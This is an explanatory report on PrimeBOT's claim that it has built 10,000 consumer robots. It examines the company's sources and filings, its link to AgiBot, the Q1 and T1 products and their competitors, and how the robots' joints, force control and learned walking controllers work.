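# PrimeBOT's 10,000th personal robot: what was made, sold and used

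## The announcement of 8 November 2026 and the company behind it

PrimeBOT (启元, Qiyuan) is a Chinese brand of small robots for private buyers. It belongs to Swancor Advanced Materials (上纬新材), a Shanghai company whose main business is resin. The brand's two products are the Q1, a foldable humanoid 88 centimetres tall, and the T1, which switches between an upright form on wheeled legs and a four-legged form. On Sunday 8 November 2026, seven weeks after both went on sale, the company said that its 10,000th "personal robot" had come off the production line. *PrimeBOT’s 10,000th personal robot rolls off production line* (Zhang, 2026), published that evening in the newspaper Global Times, presented this as a sign that large-scale manufacturing of "consumer embodied AI" is accelerating.

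Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts in the physical world through a body. While a chatbot takes in and produces text, an embodied system takes in camera images, sound and the forces on its joints, and produces movement, which changes what its sensors pick up next. Its mistakes are harder to ignore than a chatbot's wrong sentence, because a robot that misjudges a step falls over, possibly onto someone. In its reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, *关于2025年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), Swancor (上纬新材) described the consumer branch of the field as a combination of AI, robot control, perception, motion control and the integration of hardware with software. It called the home an especially hard setting because homes are not standardised like factory floors and things in them keep moving.

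The definition is broad enough that a robot vacuum cleaner arguably fits it. Companies have made those by the million for years, so Zhang's headline is news only if it refers to robots more like the Q1, which walk and talk. The term also matters politically in China. According to Swancor's reply to the exchange, "embodied intelligence" first appeared in the government's annual work report in March 2025, in a list of future industries for the state to cultivate.

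Zhang's article links one brand's production of 10,000 robots to the growth of a whole Chinese industry, then moves from manufacturing to homes, shops and schools. The production count alone can't support these broader claims. They also require evidence that the robots are what "personal robot" suggests, that people pay for them and keep using them safely, and that one company's very good fortnight is representative of the country.

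### A screen in Kunshan

The counter is on a large screen in a factory in Kunshan, a city in Jiangsu province just west of Shanghai. DoNews' *当机器人遇上中国制造* reports that it went from 9,999 to 10,000 at 10:42 in the morning. Liu Dongfang, PrimeBOT's co-president and the head of its Q business unit, stood in front of the screen with the business writer Wu Xiaobo and Jiang Nan, the China president of Lens Technology, which assembles robots at the site. The article draws on a tour of the plant on which Liu and Jiang did much of the explaining, so it is good evidence that the screen changed but weaker evidence of what the number includes. PrimeBOT uses several production sites, including Lens's, and the number is presumably the brand's total rather than Kunshan's alone.

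By early afternoon the news had reached the financial portals. 东方财富网's *上纬新材旗下启元机器人第10000台个人机器人下线* (2026), published at 14:19, reported that output had doubled from 5,000 to 10,000 in 14 days, a detail Zhang would later take from a company statement. 钛媒体's *上纬新材：消费级具身智能机器人产品“启元Q1”和“启元T1”下线1万台* (2026) gave a short summary of a stock exchange filing at 15:33, and the Global Times article followed at 20:33. A week later, *A peek inside China's fast-growing robot production line* (2026), a video from the state news agency Xinhua, repeated the count and the two-week doubling in its caption.

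None of these many reports cites a count by anyone outside the company and its manufacturing partner, so they are not separate confirmations of the number.

### Who speaks in the Global Times article

Global Times is a daily with a reputation for nationalist commentary. It belongs to the People's Daily group, which publishes the Chinese Communist Party's official newspaper. A Chinese factory that doubles its output in two weeks is a natural story for it. This is a reason to check where the interpretation comes from, but not to disbelieve the number, which Swancor also gave to its shareholders.

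The facts about PrimeBOT's output come from the company's own statement, sent to the newspaper that Sunday. Zhang cites "analysts" who say the milestone helps move personal robots from early validation to scaled manufacturing. Liu, speaking for the company, said the numbers reflect a "systematic verification" of its manufacturing, quality management and supply chain. "Industry observers" make the strongest claim, calling this an "inflection point" for Chinese consumer robotics, at which companies begin to show that a robot can be made consistently, delivered reliably and given a place in homes, retail services and education. Zhang doesn't name any of the analysts or observers or their employers.

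Wang Peng, an associate researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, is the only named outside commentator on the milestone. Wang called the 10,000 units significant for China's personal robotics sector and said the technology is beginning to move from the laboratory into households, retail and education. The "observers" list the same three settings, and it is unclear whether Wang is one of them. Zhang doesn't report that Wang had visited the factory or seen any delivery figures. Wang's opinion may well be right, but the article's only evidence for it is the company's count.

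The article's other sources, a market research firm, a ministry and Wang Xingxing, the founder of the rival robot maker Unitree, describe the industry around PrimeBOT. Wang expects commercial services to adopt robots faster than households, which fits poorly in an article about home robots. Zhang also gives a starting price of 19,999 yuan (about $3,000) and a date for the first deliveries to customers. The article doesn't include the number of robots delivered since then.

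### What Swancor told its shareholders

Swancor's shares trade in Shanghai, and its filings to the exchange open with a declaration that the board and all its directors accept legal responsibility for the truth, accuracy and completeness of the contents. Press statements carry no such declaration, so the best evidence for the 10,000 figure is the filing of 8 November, whose title translates as "Announcement on business progress". *上纬新材，利好传来！年内股价大涨超40%* (黄, 2026) gives a fairly full account of it. Swancor reported that production capacity was rising in an orderly way, that yield (the share of units that pass their tests) was good, and that 10,000 Q1 and T1 robots together had come off the production line.

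It then listed what might still go wrong:

- capacity may grow more slowly than planned;
- yield may fluctuate;
- the product may disappoint the consumers who use it;
- marketing may fall short, and so may the conversion of interest into orders;
- competition may intensify;
- the supply of core components may prove unstable.

The 10,000 robots are evidence about capacity, yield and components, at least up to the date of the filing. They are much weaker evidence about whether customers like them, whether more orders will come, or how rivals will respond.

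Listed companies write long risk lists partly to protect themselves, so not every item is an admission of a problem. Swancor's description of the stage its business has reached is more informative, because it has changed over time. On 10 July the robots were in "research and development and application-scenario validation", according to 每日经济新闻's *上纬新材：公司消费级具身智能机器人业务目前处于研发及应用场景验证阶段* (2026). By 26 October, the day after the 5,000th robot, they were in "volume production ramp-up and commercial validation". 每日经济新闻's *上纬新材：公司消费级具身智能机器人业务目前处于规模化量产爬坡及商业化验证阶段* (2026) also reports the company's warning that its ability to produce at scale, deliver and sell remained uncertain. The filing of 8 November kept the October wording. The business had clearly progressed since the summer, but on the same day that the unnamed analysts saw personal robots moving past validation, Swancor's directors still described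 theirs as being in commercial validation.

Swancor issued a further, blunter notice on 9 November, which 金融界's *上纬新材提示消费级具身智能机器人业务风险，订单增长及持续性均存不确定性* (2026) summarises. The company told investors that home use of such products was at an early stage, that nobody had yet verified whether consumer demand would last, and that it could not predict how the robots would affect its revenue or profit for 2026.

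### Swancor, AgiBot and Peng Zhihui

Zhang calls PrimeBOT a "robotics company" and does not mention Swancor. Yicai Global's *China’s Swancor Hits Limit Up as Robot Output Reaches 10,000 Units* (2026) describes PrimeBOT as a Swancor subsidiary, while IFA Berlin's *Swancor Advanced Materials*, an exhibitor entry for the electronics fair, describes it as a brand. The difference is small for most purposes, since Swancor reports the finances and answers to the regulator.

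Swancor, the company behind the toy-sized humanoid, is mainly a materials business. Materials for wind turbine blades brought in 46% of its revenue in 2025 and corrosion-resistant resins 38%, according to its reply to the exchange. It had 354 people working on materials at the end of that year and 145 on the robot team three months later.

Swancor's move into robots came with new owners. Affiliates of AgiBot (智元, Zhiyuan), a Shanghai maker of humanoid robots, took control of the company in 2025 and hold at least 63.62% of it, according to 智东西's *稚晖君掌舵的公司，半年营收8亿* (2026). Zhang describes AgiBot as the world's largest supplier of humanoid robots by shipments but does not mention its connection to PrimeBOT, so a reader would take the two for unrelated competitors.

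Swancor describes AgiBot as an "indirect shareholder" and says that the two companies operate and develop their core technology independently. However, under the takeover agreement the new controlling shareholder nominated all nine members of Swancor's board, and AgiBot licensed 14 items of software to Swancor for 26 million yuan, including tax. Swancor told the exchange that this was general-purpose code for embedded systems and communication between components, quite different from the motion control and decision-making software that distinguishes a product. It also said that the code shortened development by more than three months. That more specialised software may be Swancor's own work, but the company still had a head start that an ordinary resin maker could not have had.

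The most visible link is Peng Zhihui, co-founder and chief technology officer of AgiBot and chairman of Swancor. Peng was once in Huawei's "genius youth" recruitment programme and has a large online following under the name Zhihuijun (稚晖君). 上纬新材's *股票交易风险提示公告* (2026), Swancor's notice to investors of 26 May, states that he holds no executive or other administrative post at Swancor and takes no part in specific research and development work. By the company's account, then, he did not design the Q1. The notice adds that because Peng also has a position at AgiBot, he will be careful in public communication and marketing so that the market does not confuse his roles. Swancor included the same passage in its February *股票交易风险提示公告* (2026) and its July *股票交易风险提示公告* (2026).

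The promise of care followed questions from the regulator in January about a promotional video of the robot on Peng's account, as reported in a headline in 每日经济新闻 (National Business Daily). Peng has continued to speak publicly about the robot. In the article on the Kunshan factory, which DoNews reprinted from the outlet 数智前线, he explains why the Q1 is so small, how the company set its price and why it develops hardware and algorithms together. This does not strictly contradict the notices, since a chairman can explain a product that other people engineered. Peng Wenzheng leads research and development on the Q1, and Gao Quanzhong heads PrimeBOT's central research department. But the technical remarks come from the chairman and chief promoter, who by the company's own account does not work on the design.

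### From prototype to 10,000

The brand was less than a year old at the time of the announcement. Peng unveiled PrimeBOT and the Q1 together on 31 December 2025, as Gasgoo's *Swancor Advanced Materials announces entry into the personal robot market* reported, and a prototype appeared in January at CES, the consumer electronics fair in Las Vegas. In May Swancor told the exchange that it still had no definite plan for mass production or large-scale sales. The T1 followed on 10 July, the same day as the notice that described the business as being in research and validation.

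Pre-orders for both models opened on 23 August, with the first shipments due in September, according to IT之家's *上纬新材董事长彭志辉：机器人的终点不是站在舞台上跳舞* (2026). Sales began on 20 September. The first buyers received their robots slightly late, on 1 October, in seven cities including Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. 财经网's *启元机器人第5000台个人机器人正式下线* (2026) dates the 5,000th robot to 25 October, 35 days after sales began, and the second 5,000 took the 14 days to 8 November. The DoNews headline figure of 10,000 robots in 49 days combines these two periods, so it counts from the first day of sale, which may not be the day the first robot was built.

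## What counts as a personal robot

"Personal robot" is PrimeBOT's own term, and its meaning has developed over a year of trade fairs, slogans and press material. *Chinese firm unveils world's smallest humanoid robot* (Ngo, 2026) reports that at CES in January the company first stressed ownership, distinguishing its machines from industrial robots by their focus on "personal ownership". They would live alongside their users instead of doing one job in a fixed place.

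By the summer the emphasis had shifted to customisation. For ChinaJoy, a games and digital entertainment fair in Shanghai, PrimeBOT promised to let users define the robot's "skin" and personality, in promotional text published as 财讯网's *软硬件开源！启元机器人以“自定义”构建消费级具身智能新可能* (2026). Another promotional piece, 实况网's *百变新生，为你而来｜启元机器人将首度登陆2026ChinaJoy* (2026), declared that a robot should not be a cold, identical product of the assembly line, and that every user deserves to build a robot partner of their own. Three months later the brand celebrated its 10,000th unit off an assembly line. The shell and personality are the parts meant to differ between robots.

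The last part of the definition is use in the home. The technology site 爱范儿 (ifanr) describes PrimeBOT as a brand for individuals and households in *19999 元起，启元机器人想把「个人机器人」先卖进普通人的生活* (2026). In September a hoarding around PrimeBOT's unfinished shop in Shenzhen carried the slogan "Your first personal robot", according to *2万元的人形机器人，正走向iPhone时刻？* (易, 2026), an article for the business site Huxiu (虎嗅).

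To be testable, the definition needs conditions that a product can fail. Four seem to capture what PrimeBOT means:

- a private person or household buys the robot and keeps it;
- it works mainly at home, or wherever its owner takes it;
- it does several different things, and the owner can change what they are;
- it has a body that moves around.

The ownership condition is hard to apply to a production count, because a robot at the end of an assembly line has no owner. On 8 November PrimeBOT counted robots of two models that it hopes to sell to private people, but some will surely go elsewhere. 易 found the clearest early interest among developers, schools and robotics training companies, which want a machine for programming lessons and competitions. At the end of November, *让机器人更好玩、更有趣、更有用，启元机器人启动IP创作大赛* (张, 2026) described the robots greeting customers in shops and answering fans in livestreams.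 A Q1 in a child's bedroom is a personal robot in the January sense, but the same machine in a shop is not. The phrase is like "family car", which describes the customer the maker had in mind even if the car is used as a taxi.

### Fun before useful

On 23 August, Peng wrote that robots should enter everyone's life as a device as natural as a phone, rather than end up dancing on a stage, IT之家 reported. 爱范儿 reads the strategy as beginning with fun and working gradually towards usefulness. 张 writes of personal robots moving from "fun" to "useful and loving", where "loving" means companionship. At the World AI Conference in July, PrimeBOT used its stand to present the robots as partners to learn with, play with and keep company with, according to 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜能随行、能互动，来看个人机器人在WAIC开了间有温度的会客厅* (2026).

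Critics think this order is backwards. *个人机器人C端化，一场关于耐心的长期实验* (机器最前线, 2026) argues that successful products are useful first, then fun, and only then open to outside developers. Apple sold the first iPhone as a phone, a music player and a way onto the internet, and opened the App Store a year later. PrimeBOT offered developer kits and a skill store alongside its first robots, which suggests it hasn't yet worked out what the robots are for. *启元先手非胜手* (财经故事荟, 2026) makes the same comparison and adds that iPhone developers wrote software for needs people already had, while PrimeBOT's developers also have to help find those needs.

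A personal robot could also be modelled on the television or game console instead of the iPhone. People buy these for entertainment, and few expect them to do chores. Visitors to ChinaJoy wanted to know which of the Q1's shells were limited editions and whether they could modify them, but showed little interest in how steadily it walked, according to 爱范儿's *在 ChinaJoy，我看到了第一台科技潮玩机器人* (2026). The article compares the Q1 with designer toys and retells a story about Wang Ning, founder of the toy company Pop Mart. He refused to build a USB stick into a figure because a customer needs only one USB stick, a limit that doesn't apply to purely decorative figures.

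Fun can come first in a personal robot, but it has to last. A console stays interesting because studios keep making games for it, and a robot built for fun first will probably need developers just as much.

### What a buyer gets

Both robots come in two versions. The prices and differences below are from 智东西's *10岁小孩姐，都能轻松给机器人编程！稚晖君连发两款万元级机器人* (2026), a report on the September launch.

| Version | Price | What the dearer version adds |
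|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 19,999 yuan | |
| Q1 Explorer | 26,999 yuan | software and hardware development kits, expansion ports, full access for developers |
| T1 | 19,999 yuan | |
| T1 Pro | 29,999 yuan | a more powerful chip, all-round obstacle avoidance, automatic return to the charger, following with a load, access for developers |

Yicai Global writes that both models have open development interfaces, but the right-hand column shows that only the more expensive versions have them. The T1's ability to return to its charger on its own is also limited to the more expensive version. Someone who pays the advertised starting price for a T1 apparently gets a robot that needs more help than the one in the launch coverage.

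Tian Hua, Swancor's chief executive, wants PrimeBOT to be the "Apple" of robots, and its prices are in Apple's range. 第一财经's *启元个人机器人近2万元起售 高配版价格贵于苹果折叠屏手机* (2026) compares them with the price of the folding iPhone Duo, Apple's most expensive phone ever, which sells for 15,999 to 26,499 yuan. The Q1 Explorer costs slightly more than the most expensive Duo.

According to 机器最前线, both robots are advertised as able to practise spoken English with a child, play music, film their owner outdoors and learn new movements and personalities. The Q1 is aimed more at children and hobbyists. A ten-year-old opened the launch event by programming one, dragging blocks on a screen to set its expressions, movements and responses to sound. Other advertised functions listed by 智东西 include introductory AI courses, reminders, a record of family birthdays, a hat that turns the robot into a projector, and a one-minute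 handshake that measures heart rate and blood oxygen. Owners can 3D-print a new shell and adjust the robot's voice and temperament, which Peng compared to raising a pet.

The T1 is the four-legged model for going out. It can cross a 15-centimetre obstacle, climb a 30-degree slope and follow its owner with three kilograms of shopping. Its arm can hold an action camera, and on a spoken command the robot can circle its subject or perform the "Hitchcock" zoom, as 邓 (2026) describes in *启仔远仔，想成为第一个被你带回家的硅基伙伴*, an article for the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网). PrimeBOT also sells a station that washes the robot's feet, because people who tested the T1 worried about dirt on the floor.

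PrimeBOT talks of more serious functions, such as detecting a fall, recognising a fraudulent phone call to an elderly person or monitoring health through a wristband, but 邓 notes that most of these are still in development.

Neither robot does housework. The T1 carries three kilograms of shopping, which is about as close as either comes to doing a chore. The robot that washed, folded and hung up clothes at the launch was the H1, a larger in-house prototype that takes about half an hour to do this, according to 智东西. The Q1 has no hand capable of fine work, but PrimeBOT's technicians told 邓 that one is in development.

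爱范儿 considers this omission sensible, since today's robots may be worse at housework than a child of three or four, and promising a butler would only disappoint people. But it also changes what the buyer is paying for. 师天浩观察's *机器人进家门？价格不能超过冰箱* (2026) cites a survey of more than a thousand American consumers by the consultancy Altman Solon, in which 69% would not pay over $5,000 for a home robot. The Q1, at about $3,000, is well below that. However, 61% of respondents would pay up to $14 for each hour a robot saved them, and by that measure a robot that saves no hours is worth nothing. Its value has to come from something else, such as enjoyment or a child's education.

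### Vacuums, toys and other humanoids

A robot vacuum or lawn mower belongs to a household, works at home and moves around. It fails the definition only because it does one job and its owner can't repurpose it. Excluding it is probably right, but slightly awkward, because that one job gives people a steady reason to run it. 易 doubts that chatting and dancing will give them a steady reason to use a humanoid.

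Programmable toys are harder to exclude. In August the French company Pollen Robotics began taking orders for Microduck, a $399 robot duck 25 centimetres tall. 财经故事荟 points out that it shares the Q1's emphasis on interaction, programming and open development but costs far less, so people can buy one on a whim. An older example is Vector, which the now-defunct American company Anki sold as a companion and helper for the home. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki Vector Is a Little AI Powered Robot Now on Kickstarter* reported that it drove around on small treads and was good at getting attention, but could barely push a coffee mug.

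The four conditions don't distinguish such toys from personal robots, and PrimeBOT doesn't really either. In its ChinaJoy material, the company calls the Q1 both a "personal robot" and a designer-toy robot. The Q1 is bigger, more capable and much more expensive than Vector, but these are differences of degree.

Bumi, made by the Chinese company Noetix (松延动力), and Unitree's R1 Air are personal robots when a family buys them but teaching equipment when a school does. The same must be true of the Q1, unless the label is only marketing. Bumi is the most similar to the Q1. It is about 94 centimetres tall, can walk, run, dance and carry out a child's program, and costs 9,998 yuan, half the Q1's price. Yet Noetix's founder expects most of the company's 2026 revenue to come from education and other institutional projects, 易 reports. The R1 Air costs 29,900 yuan, 99 yuan less than a T1 Pro. Anyone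 can order an R1 on the shopping site JD.com, but 财经故事荟 describes the range as mainly for education and research.

UBTECH's U1 is a full-size humanoid companion with imitation skin and facial expressions. In its launch announcement, UBTECH (2026) gives a starting price of 119,800 yuan and suggests uses from daily companionship to hotel reception and exhibitions. UBTECH also plans to donate 100 units that reproduce the face and voice of a particular person, which takes customisation further than any printed shell. The cheapest version is a "semi-torso edition", which presumably can't move around and so doesn't qualify as a personal robot. The full-body versions would qualify when used in a home, but not in a hotel lobby.

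NEO, made by 1X, is closest to what most people imagine a home robot to be. It is designed for housework and costs about $20,000, nearly seven times as much as a standard Q1. 1X took 10,000 orders in five days in October 2025 and planned to deliver this year, but delivery has slipped to the first quarter of 2027, according to 师天浩观察.

On paper NEO meets all four conditions, but its "expert mode" complicates this. The article repeats talk circulating online that when NEO is given a chore it hasn't learned, a 1X employee controls it remotely and can see the customer's living room. If this is right, the household owns the robot's body but relies on a stranger for some of its skill. NEO would still be a personal robot, but it would be a poor example of embodied AI during those chores.

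### Is the T1 a humanoid?

Several reports treat "personal robot" and "humanoid" as the same thing. Xinhua's *A robot rolls off assembly line every 2.5 minutes* (2026) introduced the Q1 and T1 as "two new humanoid models", and the agency used the word again in its November video caption. Zhang uses only "personal robot" in the text, but the photograph above it is captioned "Humanoid robots by PrimeBOT".

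The Q1 is a humanoid, with two legs, two arms and a head. Whether the T1 is one depends on the definition. Xinhua's *From quadruped to humanoid* (2026) was more careful in July, describing it as a robot that switches between quadruped and humanoid forms. Upright, the T1 is about a metre tall and rolls on wheels at the ends of its legs. It counts as a humanoid when it is upright if a roughly human outline is enough, but not if a humanoid has to walk on two legs, in which case "a robot dog that can stand up" would be about as accurate.

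The 10,000 includes both models, so under the stricter definition it is only an upper limit on the number of humanoids. A comparison with the output of a company that makes only two-legged machines may not be like for like.

### A speaker with legs

The most common objection to the Q1 and T1 is that cheaper devices already do everything they do. 机器最前线 questions spending nearly 20,000 yuan on a machine that does a little of everything when a learning tablet can teach spoken English, a smart speaker can play music and an action camera can film a walk. 财经故事荟 reports that sceptics were calling the Q1 a smart speaker with legs even before the launch. 易 asked a member of staff why anyone would measure their pulse by shaking hands with a robot when a watch can do it, and the answer was "emotional value". A parent watching the robots in Shenzhen found them cute but too expensive as toys, and would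 first want to see real help with learning.

The reply is that none of those devices has a body that moves. 机器最前线 concedes that tablets, speakers and cameras can't combine physical presence, movement and interaction, but finds no use yet that requires all three.

Bundling alone is a weak defence. The smartphone also combined things people already owned, but it let them leave the camera and the music player at home. A family with a Q1 will keep its phones and probably its speaker, so the robot replaces very little.

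The defence is stronger where the robot is useful because it moves. A T1 can walk backwards in front of its owner, while a camera on a stabiliser needs somebody to carry it. A child who programs a Q1 sees the result get up and move, which Peng contrasted with the lines of code he saw on a screen as a child. At the launch, 邓 saw a demonstration of a robot that takes a call from a family member, goes to a particular room and fetches the person there, though 邓 still uses "if" when writing about it. That would be useful to someone whose elderly mother isn't answering the phone, and no speaker can do it.

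PrimeBOT is counting on outside developers to find more uses like this one, which may take a while. 邓 points out that a phone app costs almost the same to distribute to a hundred users as to a hundred million, while every new robot skill involves physical interaction and so costs more to develop and adapt.

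## How the Q1 and T1 move, perceive and converse

Any extra value the Q1 has over a smart speaker comes from its ability to move. It moves using motor units that PrimeBOT developed itself, each about the size of an egg and weighing about 260 grams, according to DoNews' article on the Kunshan factory. The Q1 has 22 "degrees of freedom", which roughly means 22 motorised joints. If each joint has one 260-gram unit, the units make up about 5.7 of the robot's 15 kilograms.

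### Why a finger can push the joint back

PrimeBOT calls its motor unit a "quasi-direct-drive" joint. Small electric motors turn fast but weakly, while a knee has to turn slowly and with force, so most robots have gears between the motor and the joint. A direct-drive joint has no gears, and a quasi-direct-drive joint has a strong motor and a low gear ratio, commonly around 10, so the motor turns about ten times for each turn of the joint. Industrial robot arms often use ratios of about 100.

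Two relations explain the choice. If N is the gear ratio, then, ignoring losses:

- torque at the joint = N × torque of the motor
- motor inertia felt at the joint = N² × inertia of the rotor

Torque is turning force, and the rotor is the spinning part of the motor. N is squared in the second relation because, when somebody pushes the limb, the rotor has to speed up N times as much as the limb, and the gears make the push N times weaker by the time it reaches the rotor.

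To illustrate the size of the effect with invented but plausible numbers, suppose the motor produces 0.5 newton-metres and its rotor has an inertia of 0.00001 kg·m². The limb has an inertia of 0.003 kg·m², about that of a 300-gram weight ten centimetres from the joint. A finger presses on the limb at the same distance with a force of two newtons, roughly the weight of a small apple.

| | N = 10 | N = 100 |
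|---|---|---|
| Torque available at the joint | 5 N·m | 50 N·m |
| Rotor inertia felt at the joint | 0.001 kg·m² | 0.1 kg·m² |
| Movement after a tenth of a second of pushing | 14 degrees | about half a degree |

The finger mostly has to move the limb at the low ratio, but at the high ratio the rotor feels more than thirty times as heavy as the limb.

The gears also multiply the motor's friction by N, which widens the gap. Friction of 0.005 newton-metres at the rotor becomes 0.05 at the joint when N is 10, and 0.5 when N is 100. The finger supplies only 0.2 newton-metres, so the high-ratio joint wouldn't move.

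A low gear ratio makes the motor run hotter. To produce the same torque at the joint, a motor needs ten times as much current with a ratio of 10 as with a ratio of 100, and the heat in its windings grows with the square of the current. A robot with low-ratio joints can walk lightly but gets hot if it holds a deep crouch.

At the factory, Liu moved a joint gently and said even a child could do it with one finger. The joint was presumably unpowered. If so, the demonstration is good evidence of a low gear ratio, but it doesn't show how the joint behaves when the motor is running, which depends on software.

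### Force control

The traditional way to run a robot joint is to command an angle. The controller applies as much torque as it takes to get there, whether the obstacle is gravity or somebody's hand. Under force control the software commands torque instead, usually with a rule like this one:

torque = k × (target angle − actual angle) + d × (target speed − actual speed)

The first term acts like a spring with stiffness k, and the second like a shock absorber with damping d. Engineers add other terms, for instance to hold the limb up against gravity. The spring and shock absorber exist only in code, so the robot can change them within milliseconds. The finger from the example would push a resting joint about 0.6 degrees off target at a stiffness of 20 newton-metres per radian, and 11 degrees off at a stiffness of 1.

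Gasgoo calls the Q1's method "compliant impedance control", the engineering name for rules of this kind. Liu explained that the robot needs plenty of power while walking but must soften quickly when it hits something. In the formula, this means a high k that drops on contact. PrimeBOT uses the same ability to protect people when the robot falls or somebody picks it up.

The robot has to detect contact before it can soften in response. Gasgoo reports force sensors on every joint, which would be unusual for this design. Quasi-direct drive has so little friction between motor and joint that the motor's current already gives a fair estimate of the joint's torque. 邓 reports that developers can control the Q1 down to the current in each joint, so "force sensors" may be a loose description of current measurement. Either method would detect contact. 邓 also repeats the statement that the joint comes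 close to the precision of industrial force-controlled joints with harmonic gears, which are compact, high-ratio gears with almost no play, but no published measurement accompanies it.

### Why small is harder

Peng said in Kunshan that integrating joints, sensors and electronics gets harder as the robot shrinks. In theory, though, smaller robots should have an advantage in torque. A robot with every dimension halved weighs an eighth as much and has limbs half as long, so it needs a sixteenth of the torque, while its motors still produce roughly an eighth.

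In practice the weight doesn't fall that fast, because cameras, circuit boards and connectors don't shrink with the body. If the Q1 were scaled up proportionally to 1.70 metres, it would weigh about 108 kilograms. Its small motors therefore have to carry a robot that is heavy for its size, and adding gears would bring back the N² problem. The same few hundredths of a millimetre of play between gear teeth also cause a larger angular error in a smaller gear.

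A short robot also falls faster. A small lean grows almost threefold in roughly √(h/g), where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. This time is about 0.21 seconds for a robot of the Q1's height and 0.30 seconds for an adult-sized one, so the shorter robot's balancing software has about 30% less time to react.

### Joints, weight, battery and computer

The basic dimensions come from the August pre-order announcement, in Leiphone's *上纬新材“启元机器人”正式开启预订* (2026). Other figures are harder to establish. The directory Humanoid.Guide marks its entries for both robots "Not Verified". Its *PrimeBOT Q1* states that PrimeBOT has not confirmed the Q1's weight, top speed, payload or running time. The pre-order announcement does give the weight, so the entry is incomplete or out of date. The entry also lists a price of $12,000, about four times the real one.

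Humanoid.Guide's *PrimeBOT T1* gives the T1 16 degrees of freedom, but no better source supports that figure. The same entry gives a height of 60 centimetres, a weight of 8.5 kilograms and a running time of four hours, which all conflict with other reports. It also assigns six of the 16 degrees of freedom to the hands but counts no fingers. The 60 centimetres might be the robot's height on four legs, but that wouldn't explain the difference in weight.

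The K1, a robot of similar size from Booster Robotics, another Chinese maker, provides a comparison. It plays in robot football competitions, and RoboCup's *K1 Product Specifications* (2026) gives the kind of detail that PrimeBOT's launch material lacks.

| | Q1 | T1 | K1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Height | 88 cm | about 100 cm upright | 95 cm |
| Weight | about 15 kg | about 16 kg | about 19.5 kg |
| Degrees of freedom | 22 | 16 (unverified) | 22 |
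| Battery life | unconfirmed | about 2–3 hours | 30 or 80 minutes of walking, depending on the battery |
| Computer | unconfirmed | Orin chip in the T1 Pro | Jetson Orin NX, 117 trillion operations per second |

The T1's runtime of two to three hours comes from 机器最前线, which doesn't specify what the robot is doing. Rolling on wheels takes less energy than walking, and standing still takes even less, so the figure may be compatible with the K1's. The Q1 walks on two legs and weighs less than the K1. If its battery is comparable, a reasonable guess is about an hour of continuous walking, or much longer sitting and talking. The owner can swap the battery with one hand.

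Orin is a family of Nvidia chips for robots and vehicles. Some are several times faster than others, so the name alone doesn't show how powerful the T1 Pro's computer is. The K1, a small humanoid, has 22 joints according to its specification, with six in each leg, four in each arm and two in the neck. The Q1 also has 22 and may well divide them in the same way.

Before the launch, 向 (2026) reported in the Leiphone article *启元机器人开卖，人形机器人迎来进家庭时刻* that the T1 could carry about five kilograms and pull about 90. At the launch, PrimeBOT said it could carry three kilograms while following its owner and ten while standing still.

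### How the T1 changes form

PrimeBOT describes the T1's design as a "Transformer" architecture, referring to the toys rather than the neural networks in language models. The four-legged and upright forms use the same body, so the upright robot's arms presumably serve as its front legs. 智东西 reports that a telescopic camera retracts automatically during the change. At the launch, 邓 saw a T1 backflip from four legs into its upright form.

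Each form suits a different floor. Upright, the T1 rolls on two wheels, can turn on the spot and, by PrimeBOT's figures, makes less than 43 decibels of noise, about as much as a quiet room. Its motors must constantly correct its balance, much as a person moves their hand to keep a broom upright on their palm. On four legs, its centre of mass sits above a wide base, so it can stand without constant correction and step over things that would stop a wheel. When its battery falls below 5%, the T1 drops onto four legs and lies down, because it would topple if the power failed while it was upright.

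The T1's transformation may be the most impressive movement either robot makes. It is unclear whether the T1 learned it or follows a fixed sequence written by engineers. A fixed sequence is possible because moving from one known posture to another is much easier to script than walking across an unfamiliar room.

### Brain, cerebellum and hardware

Peng divides the robot into three layers. A "brain" perceives the surroundings and plans, a "cerebellum" coordinates the whole body's movement, and the hardware carries out that movement. Both terms are common in Chinese robotics. PrimeBOT develops all three layers together. Peng considers this an important reason its products are competitive, because hardware and algorithms developed separately can fit together badly.

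The company presented three AI models in September, and they fit this scheme fairly well. PrimeVista, part of the brain, interprets camera images and the user's requests, then chooses the task. PrimeMotion, part of the cerebellum, controls soft and safe movement. PrimeGo connects the two because it handles perception for moving around in both of the T1's forms and on different floors, including carpet and stairs.

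If an owner asks a T1 to follow them, the brain has to turn the sound into words, recognise the words as a request and pick out the right person in the camera image. It then sends the cerebellum a simple command, such as a direction and a speed. The cerebellum converts that into target positions for every joint, typically about 50 times a second in robots of this kind. The joint controllers apply the spring-and-damper rule, often around a thousand times a second.

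The brain and cerebellum are separate mainly because they need different response times. A one-second pause before an answer is slightly annoying in conversation, but a robot that starts to fall will hit the floor if it waits one second for instructions. So the brain can be a large, slow model, possibly on a distant server, while the cerebellum has to run inside the robot. 智东西 and 邓 don't report how much of PrimeVista runs on board.

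### Learning to walk in simulation

Engineers used to write walking controllers by hand, from equations of balance. Today they commonly train the controllers by reinforcement learning, in which a neural network tries movements and receives a numerical reward for good ones. A real robot would break long before it had practised enough, so engineers train the network in a physics simulator that runs thousands of copies of the robot at once.

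The network receives the angles and speeds of the joints, the tilt of the body and the requested walking speed. It returns a target angle for each joint, which the spring-and-damper rule turns into a torque. The reward goes up when the robot moves at the requested speed and stays upright, and down when it jerks or wastes energy. At first nearly every copy falls over.

A controller that has learned the quirks of its simulator will fail on a real floor. To prevent this, engineers randomly vary the simulated friction, terrain, body weight and motor strength, and occasionally push the robot. A controller that copes with all these variations has a good chance of working in the real world. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained controllers this way for two real humanoids, Unitree's G1 and Booster's T1, which is unrelated to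 the T1 in this report. Training took about 15 minutes on a single high-end gaming graphics card.

Walking is therefore no longer a rare achievement for a robot company. Low-ratio joints also help, because they reduce gear friction, which is among the hardest things to simulate accurately. Gasgoo lists a smaller gap between simulation and reality among the Q1's benefits.

PrimeBOT probably trains its robots along these lines. It has a simulator, since it gives outside developers a platform for testing programs in simulation before running them on a robot. At the launch, it disclosed only how much work had gone into PrimeMotion. According to 智东西, the team "deconstructed" 1,235 real robots and went through 152 versions of the model, while 邓 writes of test data from more than 1,200 robots. Recording data from robots would directly help to train a controller, but taking them apart would not.

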